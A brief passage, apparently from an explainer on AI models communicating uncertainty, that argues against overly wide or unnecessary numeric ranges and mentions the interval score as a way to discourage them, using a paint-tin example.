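The objection is stronger against ranges that are too wide to guide a decision, and against answers that give a range for every number. Developers can discourage overly wide ranges with the interval score. To avoid giving too many ranges, a model has to judge which uncertainties could change what the user does. For example, if the user only wants to know whether one 2.5-litre tin will be enough, the model can answer "no" without giving a range.
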